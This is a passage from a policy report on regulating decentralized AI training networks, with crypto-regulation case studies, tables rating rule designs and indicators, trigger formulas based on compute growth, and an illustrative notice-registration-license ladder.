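A lot of hardware did leave. The United States' share of the network's computing power rose from 10.6% in January 2021 to 37.8% a year later. Kazakhstan's rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 18.1% in August 2021, then fell to 13.2% by January 2022 after power shortages, an internet shutdown, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered miners. The network's total computing power hit a low in late June 2021, but it had more than tripled by December and set a record in February 2022.

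Covert Bitcoin mining in China lasted for years. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) cites an estimate that put China's share slightly above 14% at most a few months earlier, behind only the United States and Russia, but nobody had data on where in China the miners were. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), a Reuters report, gives another firm's estimate of 15–20% and says cheap electricity and a data center boom were drawing miners back.

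The ban reduced China's share of global mining, but it also left officials unable to count the mining that remained, even though China's government has unusually strong control over the internet and the power supply. A government that wanted to limit total mining worldwide would have achieved almost nothing.

### New York's virtual currency license

New York is an example of a small part of a large market imposing a demanding license. In June 2015, the state finalized rules that required virtual currency exchanges and similar businesses to get a license called a BitLicense. The application fee was $5,000, but Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*, reports that one exchange spent nearly $50,000 on its application and another about $100,000, mostly on paperwork and legal help.

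By that August, 22 companies had applied and at least 10 had left the New York market, though most of the best-funded companies stayed. Of those that left, a few moved offices out of the state, but most just stopped serving New York customers. Kraken, an exchange based in San Francisco, said the license cost more than its business in New York was worth. LocalBitcoins said only large companies could reasonably get a license, according to the magazine Reason.

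The delays were worse than the fees. By May 2018, the state had granted only five of these licenses, and the company that received the fifth had waited almost three years. Wieczner (2018) notes in *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* that Japan, whose system was also strict, issued 16 licenses to exchanges in less than a year. The top lawyer at one company still waiting said that no single requirement was unreasonable, but that the process should not take three years.

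The license helped some of the companies that obtained it. Bitstamp, an exchange that had spent up to $100,000 on its application, told CoinDesk that access to New York customers had brought it revenue and market share. In 2020, the state introduced a conditional license for newcomers working with a company the state had already approved. This made entry easier but gave established companies a role in deciding who could enter.

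New York may also have lost track of some exchanges. In April 2018, the state's attorney general sent questions to 13 of them. Binance, Kraken and Gate.io refused to answer, saying they did not operate in New York, according to the trade site CoinGeek. Bloomberg's *Three Crypto Exchanges May Be Operating Illegally, N.Y. Says* reports that the attorney general's office later referred all three to the state's financial regulator for possibly operating there illegally. The referral shows how little the state knew about companies outside its licensing system, though it did not prove that the three had operated in New York.

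New York's case supports the entrenchment claim better than the relocation claim, since few companies had to move anything. It is only one case, and the exchanges had reasons to exaggerate the burden. Many may have been too small to protect their customers' money properly, which the license was meant to ensure.

### Networks that already cross borders

Volunteer networks do not have to move hardware to escape a national rule, because their participants can already be in many countries. INTELLECT-1, for example, used machines on several continents. If one country required a license, the organizer could register a company elsewhere and continue with the same participants. Kraken's chief executive suggested that companies facing New York's license do something similar by setting up a shell company in Wyoming for $100.

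Participants in the country with the rule would then have to choose whether to leave the network, hide, or break the law openly. Suppose that six of the 17 participants in a 12-week run live there. If all six leave and nobody replaces them, the other 11 need about 18 and a half weeks to finish. The country has then delayed the model by six and a half weeks, but it has lost its contact with the organizer and is no better protected from the finished model, which anyone can still download. If the six hide and keep training instead, the country gains nothing, because the model is finished on schedule.

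Hiding would in one respect be easier for training participants than for miners. According to the Cambridge center, a miner who connects through a distant proxy loses some income, because even a brief delay can make completed work worthless. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates only about every 20 minutes, so a small delay would hardly matter to them. However, they send much more data than miners. Even compressed, an update to a model of that size is probably a gigabyte or two, which makes a proxy more expensive and its traffic easier to notice.

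Rules can also change how developers design their systems. New York's license did not cover Airbitz, because the company did not hold customers' money. When the license took effect, the head of Airbitz said the episode should remind people to support decentralization. If a law on training placed heavy duties on organizers, developers would have a similar reason to build networks without organizers. They might do so anyway, since several already aim for permissionless networks, but such a law could speed this up.

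### What large jurisdictions can still reach

A network whose organizer moves abroad is still within the law's reach, because it needs things that large countries can influence, starting with chips. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, since low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips needed. They suggest also controlling the equipment that connects chips within a server and the speed of the chips' memory. Fast memory can make up almost half the cost of the most advanced chips, and training over the internet still requires it. These controls have less effect on chips that people already own, or on consumer chips that anyone can buy.

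Networks that pay contributors in cryptocurrency tokens also need exchanges where people can turn the tokens into ordinary money. Moving between countries does not always protect an exchange. Binance left China in 2017 and for years declined to name a headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to violating money-laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. A government could use similar pressure to stop exchanges from trading the token of a network that refused to name a contact. This would not work against unpaid volunteers, and contributors could still trade tokens directly with one another.

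U.S. rules could also cover websites that host finished models. The best known, Hugging Face, is an American company. If Hugging Face removed a model, fewer people would come across it, but determined users would still find copies. After someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, people shared it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host.

A government can also impose duties on anyone who serves its market, wherever they are based, as the GDPR does and as the AI Act does for models offered in the EU. The effects can be strong. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than websites with a large share. They suspect this was because of the size of the possible fines, which the GDPR bases on worldwide revenue. But companies comply with such laws to keep selling in Europe, and a network that gives its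 model away loses no income if Europe excludes it.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining suggests that governments should not rely too heavily on this kind of leverage. The largest maker of mining machines was Chinese, and the government banned trading as well as mining, but mining continued in China. The United States and the EU together would have leverage over more of the chips, exchanges and websites that a training network uses. They would have to agree on a rule, though, and they are more likely to agree on a modest duty than on a ban.

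### Designs that raise or lower each risk

The table rates possible rules based on this evidence. The ratings are judgments, because no government has yet tried any of these rules on a volunteer network.

| Design | Risk of entrenchment | Risk of relocation or hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Duties above 10^26 FLOP for every training method | Low | Low, since few developers qualify and most want access to large markets |
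| The same duties, with a revenue test | Very low | Low, but the rule exempts a large network with no revenue |
| Short notice above 10^23 FLOP for every training method | Low | Low |
| License above 10^22 FLOP for every training method, in one country | High | High |
| License for decentralized training only | Very high | High for organizers, and participants may hide |
| Ban on decentralized training in one country | Very high | High, with little effect on the finished models |
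| Liability for cloud companies and websites that serve a network | High for unfamiliar projects | Medium, since participants may switch to their own chips and foreign hosts |

An organizer will consider moving when complying costs more than leaving. If registering abroad and getting legal advice cost $50,000, nobody would do it to avoid a $4,000 notice, but many would to avoid a license that could cost $1.8 million in idle chips. This also suggests that countries should accept one another's notices. If ten countries each required their own, the cost of filing for a $1.7 million run would rise from about 0.2% of the run's cost to 2.4%.

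Where a license is necessary, a deadline for officials would prevent delays like those New York's applicants faced. An application could count as approved after 30 days unless the regulator gave a reason to refuse it. Automatic approval makes sense for smaller runs, where a mistake would do little harm, but it would be reckless for a model that might be dangerous.

Cloud companies and model hosts need clear limits on their liability. A law could protect them if they acted on official warnings and checked that a network had filed its notice. They would then have less reason to turn away every small project, and officials could still pressure a network that ignored the rule.

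If a country placed the duty on participants within its borders, an organizer could not avoid it by moving abroad, but the duty would fall on the people least able to meet it. If it applied only to owners of data-center chips, and only when the organizer had filed no notice in any country, hobbyists would have no reason to hide and the organizer would have little to gain by leaving.

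## Which indicators should trigger stronger measures

A short notice imposes so little burden that a government could require one now. A license or a ban is far more burdensome, so a government that wants to hold these in reserve has to decide in advance what would justify them. It needs indicators it can track and a trigger value for each stronger measure.

### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator changes early enough for a government to respond before harm occurs. People outside the project can measure it, and developers cannot easily manipulate it. It also has to track the risk, or officials will react to growth that does not increase it.

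Training computation does well on most of these tests, which is why Heim and Koessler recommend it as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best in this role. It warns that the thresholds could need frequent updates as algorithms improve.

The table rates eight candidates. The ratings are judgments.

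| Indicator | Early? | Hard to manipulate? | Tied to the risk? | Who could measure it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest completed run | Partly | Fairly | Fairly | Researchers, regulators | Projects' papers, Epoch AI's data |
| Computing power of the largest network | Yes | Only with checks | Fairly | Network operators, researchers | A few dashboards and estimates |
| Abilities of decentralized models, and their lag | No | Partly | Closely | Government institutes, independent testers | Mostly developers' own scores |
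| Computation needed for a dangerous ability | Yes | Fairly | Closely | Government institutes, with companies' help | No reliable figure |
| Share of training done by reinforcement learning | Yes | Fairly | Loosely | AI companies | Scattered disclosures |
| Participation without approval | Yes | Partly | Loosely | Anyone | Projects' rules for joining |
| Funding | Yes | Partly | Loosely | Researchers, financial regulators | Company announcements |
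| Deliberate avoidance of rules | Sometimes | No | Closely | Cloud companies, whistleblowers, investigators | Very little |

### Runs and networks

The size of the largest completed run is the easiest indicator to calculate, because most projects publish their parameter and training token counts. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that Epoch's main database covers only announced models, so models appear late and secret ones never appear. The database also covers small models poorly. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable enough to be included. The largest decentralized runs are in this size range, so a government would need to keep its own list.

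A network's computing power rises before its next training run is finished, so it gives an earlier warning than the finished run does. Pluralis Research has a dashboard for its network. The network that trained Covenant-72B rewards participants through a system built on an existing blockchain, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Outsiders may be able to track such payments, but not always to identify the account holders.

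Deciding which operations to count is difficult. Epoch AI put this network's speed at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, enough for a run of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. But the training figures that Lidin and colleagues published imply a useful speed of only about 8 × 10^16, which would give about 7 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period. Only the first estimate would exceed a trigger of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A law would have to specify that only useful operations count and let officials check them. Otherwise a project could count idle machines to attract investors, or present itself as two smaller networks to avoid regulation.

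### What the models can do

Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring the danger, but they are usually run after training, when every participant may already have a copy of the model. Scores also change during training. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff* reported a score of 61.1% on the MMLU test for the 72-billion-parameter model, apparently before training had finished, while Lidin and colleagues later reported 67.1%.

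General tests like MMLU also reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. Testing for that takes specialists and isn't getting easier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in the title of one post that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

The models' lag behind the frontier is a poor trigger, because it can stay the same while they approach a dangerous ability.

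Officials would most like to know how much training computation a dangerous ability requires. Nobody has a reliable figure, but a government could find an upper limit by identifying the model trained with the least computation that is known to have the ability. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that ability would require at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

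The estimate would need regular revision. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while stronger defenses are a reason to raise it, as is evidence that models above it are harmless.

### Signs that the trend is about to change

Four of the candidates are more useful for predicting growth, or for deciding whom to investigate, than as triggers.

A shift toward reinforcement learning would make it easier to train on scattered machines. In the INTELLECT-2 training run, generating attempts at problems took four times as much computation as updating the model, according to Epoch AI, so about 80% of the work could be done on machines that did not need fast connections to one another. If leading companies disclosed that reinforcement learning now made up most of their training, officials would have reason to expect faster growth in decentralized runs,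 though how much faster would be hard to predict.

It is easy to check whether a network lets people join without approval, since anyone can read its rules or try to join. Open participation does not make a model more capable, but it makes a training run harder to stop. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for stronger measures on a permissionless network than on one with an organizer who can obey an order to stop.

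Developers usually raise money before they get chips, so funding can be an early sign of a large training run. A 10^25 run would cost about $35 million at the rental price given earlier, so officials should take an interest in a project that raises that much for a single run. Funding alone doesn't justify more than a conversation, because a company may spend the money on salaries or on running finished models.

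Evidence that someone is deliberately avoiding the rules is alarming but hard to find. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could recognize a divided training run by how much data a group of machines sends and which addresses it contacts. But INTELLECT-1's machines synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the pattern harder to recognize by lengthening the interval. Failing to detect a divided run is therefore weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the rules.

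Officials should also distinguish between avoiding regulation and stating an aim that could make regulation harder. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* openly aims to break the concentration of computing power on which regulators rely, but publishing a method breaks no rule. Evidence that a project is actually avoiding regulation is a reason to investigate that project before writing new rules for everyone else.

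### From a danger level to a trigger

Run size is the only candidate with enough published history to support a numerical trigger. The formula for a measure's latest starting size also gives the trigger:

S = D / g^L

As before, D is the size at which runs become dangerous, g is the yearly growth of the largest run, and L is the lead time in years. A government that knows its lead time can watch for the first run that reaches S.

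Whether the largest decentralized run so far should trigger stronger measures depends on how fast such runs are growing. Suppose the danger level is 10^26 FLOP and the government needs two years of lead time. If runs grow 20-fold a year, the trigger is 10^26 / 400, or 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23, has already passed it, so the government is late. If runs grow fivefold a year, the trigger is 10^26 / 25, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. No decentralized run has come near that level, so the government can still wait.

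Waiting would stop being reasonable if the compute used in decentralized training runs grew about 14-fold a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 208 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and growth at that rate would close the gap in about two years. Growth since INTELLECT-1 has been between threefold and eightfold a year, depending on which runs one counts, so on this simple calculation waiting is still reasonable.

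It leaves no room for officials to find out late. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, left a whole year of recent data out of their forecast because models reach Epoch AI's database a handful of months after release. If officials learn of a record run d years after it finishes, the trigger has to be lower:

S = D / g^(L + d)

Better algorithms lower it again. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of a each year, and networks benefit fully, g becomes g × a. The table assumes a two-year lead time, a danger level of 10^26 FLOP when the record run finishes, a six-month delay, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

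| Yearly growth | Simple trigger | With late detection | With late detection and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Fivefold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^21 |

Covenant-72B is above every trigger in the last column, even at threefold growth. Networks will probably gain less from new algorithms than the column assumes, so the true triggers are higher, but the column shows how little slack a two-year lead time leaves. Even without algorithmic gains, runs growing fivefold a year from Covenant-72B would reach the late-detection trigger in about January 2027.

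A government can set a higher trigger if it learns about runs sooner. If organizers filed a notice three months before a run finished, officials would know about it nine months earlier than if they found out six months after it finished. At fivefold annual growth, and ignoring improvements in algorithms, that would raise the trigger from 1.8 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24.

Shortening the lead time helps more. If legislators passed a law in advance and left only one year of preparation for later, the fivefold trigger in the last column would rise from 1.1 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^24, which is well above any decentralized run so far.

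### False alarms and missed alarms

An error in the expected growth rate can make a government act too early or too late. If officials expect 20-fold growth and the true rate is fivefold, the simple formula would lead them to act at 2.5 × 10^23 instead of 4 × 10^24. That is about 1.7 years too early, and harmless projects would bear the burden for that time. If officials expect fivefold growth and the true rate is 20-fold, they would wait for a run of 4 × 10^24. Runs would then reach 10^26 in just under 13 months, so a measure that takes two years would arrive 11 months late. Since nobody can recall a published model, it makes sense to accept some risk of acting too early with measures that impose little burden.

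Fixed thresholds produce more false alarms as training gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers models within a factor of ten of the largest run. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would be convenient for a regulator with a small staff, but as the frontier advanced, larger and larger decentralized runs would fall below the threshold.

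Even a notification requirement could produce many filings. If it applied to all training runs of at least 10^23 FLOP, whatever the method, it would have covered most of the 324 models that Epoch AI counted by May 2025, nearly all of which were trained in ordinary data centers. Asking on the form whether strangers can join the run would let officials identify the few relevant cases.

Missed alarms are most likely when a network improves a model someone else trained. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pretraining, while improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in computation. If a network downloaded a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and used 1% as much computation to improve it, it would use only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold for requiring a notice. At best, the result could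 match a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Counting the computation used to train the original model would close this gap, but it would also cover hobbyists who make small changes to large models. Regularly testing the strongest modified models would be a better way to find dangerous ones.

Officials can also combine indicators. Suppose two indicators each detect 80% of threats and each give a false alarm in 20% of years without a threat, independently of each other. A government that acts when either indicator is triggered detects 96% of threats but has a false alarm in 36% of years without one. If it waits for both, it detects only 64% of threats, but the false alarm rate falls to 4%. Real indicators tend to rise together, so combining them would change these rates less. Still, one indicator should be enough for a light measure like registration, while a restriction should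 normally require two.

A trigger is useless if officials do nothing when a run reaches it. They may dispute the measurement, especially when estimates of one network's speed differ elevenfold. A law can make inaction harder by naming the data source, the official who must declare that a run has reached the trigger, and the deadline for doing so.

### What happened with crypto-assets

In 2018, crypto-assets such as Bitcoin were growing quickly, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, judged that they did not yet pose a material risk to global financial stability. It reached this judgment because the crypto market was small compared with the financial system and had few links to it, according to HSF Kramer's *FSB publishes report on crypto assets* (2018). Today's argument for delaying stronger measures on decentralized training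 is much the same.

In *Crypto-assets* (2018), the FSB set out what it would monitor, including the market's size and growth, prices, sales of new tokens, trading in derivatives, banks' holdings, and use in payments. It chose these measures partly because they were easy to obtain, repeat and compare between countries. Most came from public websites, and the FSB warned that traders could inflate some of them, for example by buying from themselves. Banks' holdings would have shown more directly whether trouble could spread, but reliable figures were scarce. The FSB did not set a threshold on any measure for recommending new rules.

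In 2021 the crypto-asset market grew 3.5-fold to $2.6 trillion. The FSB's *Assessment of Risks to Financial Stability from Crypto-assets* found that its links to major banks were still limited, but warned that the risk could escalate rapidly. It also noted that rapid change and data gaps made turning points hard to recognize. The report came out on February 16, 2022. The G20's finance ministers met over the next two days and urged the FSB to speed up its work on regulation.

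TerraUSD, a token meant to hold a steady value, then collapsed in May 2022. The FSB published draft recommendations in October, and the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November. The FSB (2023) completed its framework in July 2023, after strengthening the draft's provisions on protecting customers' assets, conflicts of interest and cooperation across borders. Rapid growth and political pressure had therefore moved the FSB to act before the crashes, which then changed what it recommended.

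The FSB had acted earlier on one part of the market, "global stablecoins", which are tokens with a steady value that people might use in many countries. It issued recommendations for them in October 2020, after Facebook had announced plans for one called Libra but before any had become a major means of payment. A credible plan gave regulators more warning than market figures did, which is another reason to ask organizers about training runs before they start.

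The 2023 framework came too late to prevent large losses for investors, but not clearly too late to protect the wider financial system, which is the FSB's job. Damage to that system was limited, although one American bank with crypto customers closed and the downturn may have contributed to another's failure. The FSB may also have been lucky that the crypto market crashed before its links to banks had grown.

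National governments then had to adopt the recommendations, and the FSB (2025) found significant gaps in how they had done so. Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local — and arbitrage-ready* (2025) reports that three years and eight months after the G20's request, only 11 of the jurisdictions reviewed, or 39%, had finished a framework covering risks to financial stability. Training runs growing fivefold a year would become about 365 times larger in that time.

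The data problem has lasted even longer. *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261012)* (kiffmeister, 2026) summarizes a new FSB report on stablecoins, which found that authorities still rely on opaque private data providers and struggle to tell where users are. Eight years of monitoring had not given regulators the information they needed. A government watching decentralized training should therefore require the important data at the start rather than expect public data to improve by itself.

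### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below combines proposals from several authors with the trigger formula. None of them has endorsed this combination, and the numbers are examples. It assumes that legislators pass all three steps in one law, with the stronger duties taking effect only when triggered. It also assumes a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, fivefold growth, one year to put a license into operation, and a six-month delay in detection.

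On these assumptions, the threshold for a license is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if networks gain nothing from better algorithms, and 1.7 × 10^24 if they benefit fully. Run size alone is not enough to decide what to do between those values, so the ladder uses the lower one to trigger closer study and the higher one, together with test results, to trigger restriction.

| Step | Trigger | What follows | Closest support | Stepping down |
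|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A planned run of 10^23 FLOP or more | The organizer names a contact and files a short form | Heim and Koessler, Casper and colleagues | Raise the limit if two yearly reviews find that models of this size add no danger |
| Registration | A decentralized run of 1.7 × 10^24, or a network able to complete one in 100 days | The network registers, reports its computing power, and arranges independent tests | Casper and colleagues; Rahman, for hardware | Return to notice after two years without a run or network of this size |
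| Restriction | A decentralized run of 9 × 10^24, and testers cannot rule out that larger ones would add a dangerous ability | Larger runs need a license | Scher and colleagues; Karnofsky, for safeguards tied to abilities | Expires after two years unless legislators renew it, or sooner if tests find no added danger |

The support is only partial. Heim and Koessler consider notification a main purpose of compute thresholds, but they discuss ones far above 10^23. Casper and colleagues favor registering advanced models. Rahman favors registering clusters of chips, at a much lower limit than today's networks would need for the second step.

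Scher and colleagues would immediately require permission for training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, so they would regard this ladder as dangerously slow. Karnofsky, who wrote about companies' models, would rely more on tests of ability than on the size of training runs. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept reporting but would probably reject the license, since they oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

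The second step applies when a network's useful computing power reaches about 2 × 10^17 operations per second. The network behind Covenant-72B reached less than half of that. As of December 2026, the largest known runs are therefore above the level for a notice but below the level for registration.

Moving up requires only one qualifying observation, while moving down from registration takes two years, so a network can't escape its duties by pausing between large runs. The license has an expiry date because Heim and Koessler's condition for precautions based on computation is that regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary. Registration would continue after the license expired, so officials would still see whether runs were growing.

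A license requirement triggered by decentralized runs should not give large companies an advantage. Applying it to every training method would avoid that, but with a threshold of 9 × 10^24 FLOP it would cover even more than the 103 to 306 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP. A narrower rule could cover any run of that size whose finished model nobody could withdraw, whether a volunteer network or a company trained it. If companies were already giving away models with the same dangerous ability, a license for networks alone would fail the third step's test, because the networks would not be adding any new danger.

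The danger level matters more than any other number in the ladder. If it were 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, every trigger after the notice would be ten times lower. Registration would begin at 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which Covenant-72B passed in March 2026. A run less than twice as large as Covenant-72B would meet the size condition for a license. Testing which abilities appear at which model sizes would narrow the estimate of the danger level, and that would improve the triggers more than counting the runs more precisely.
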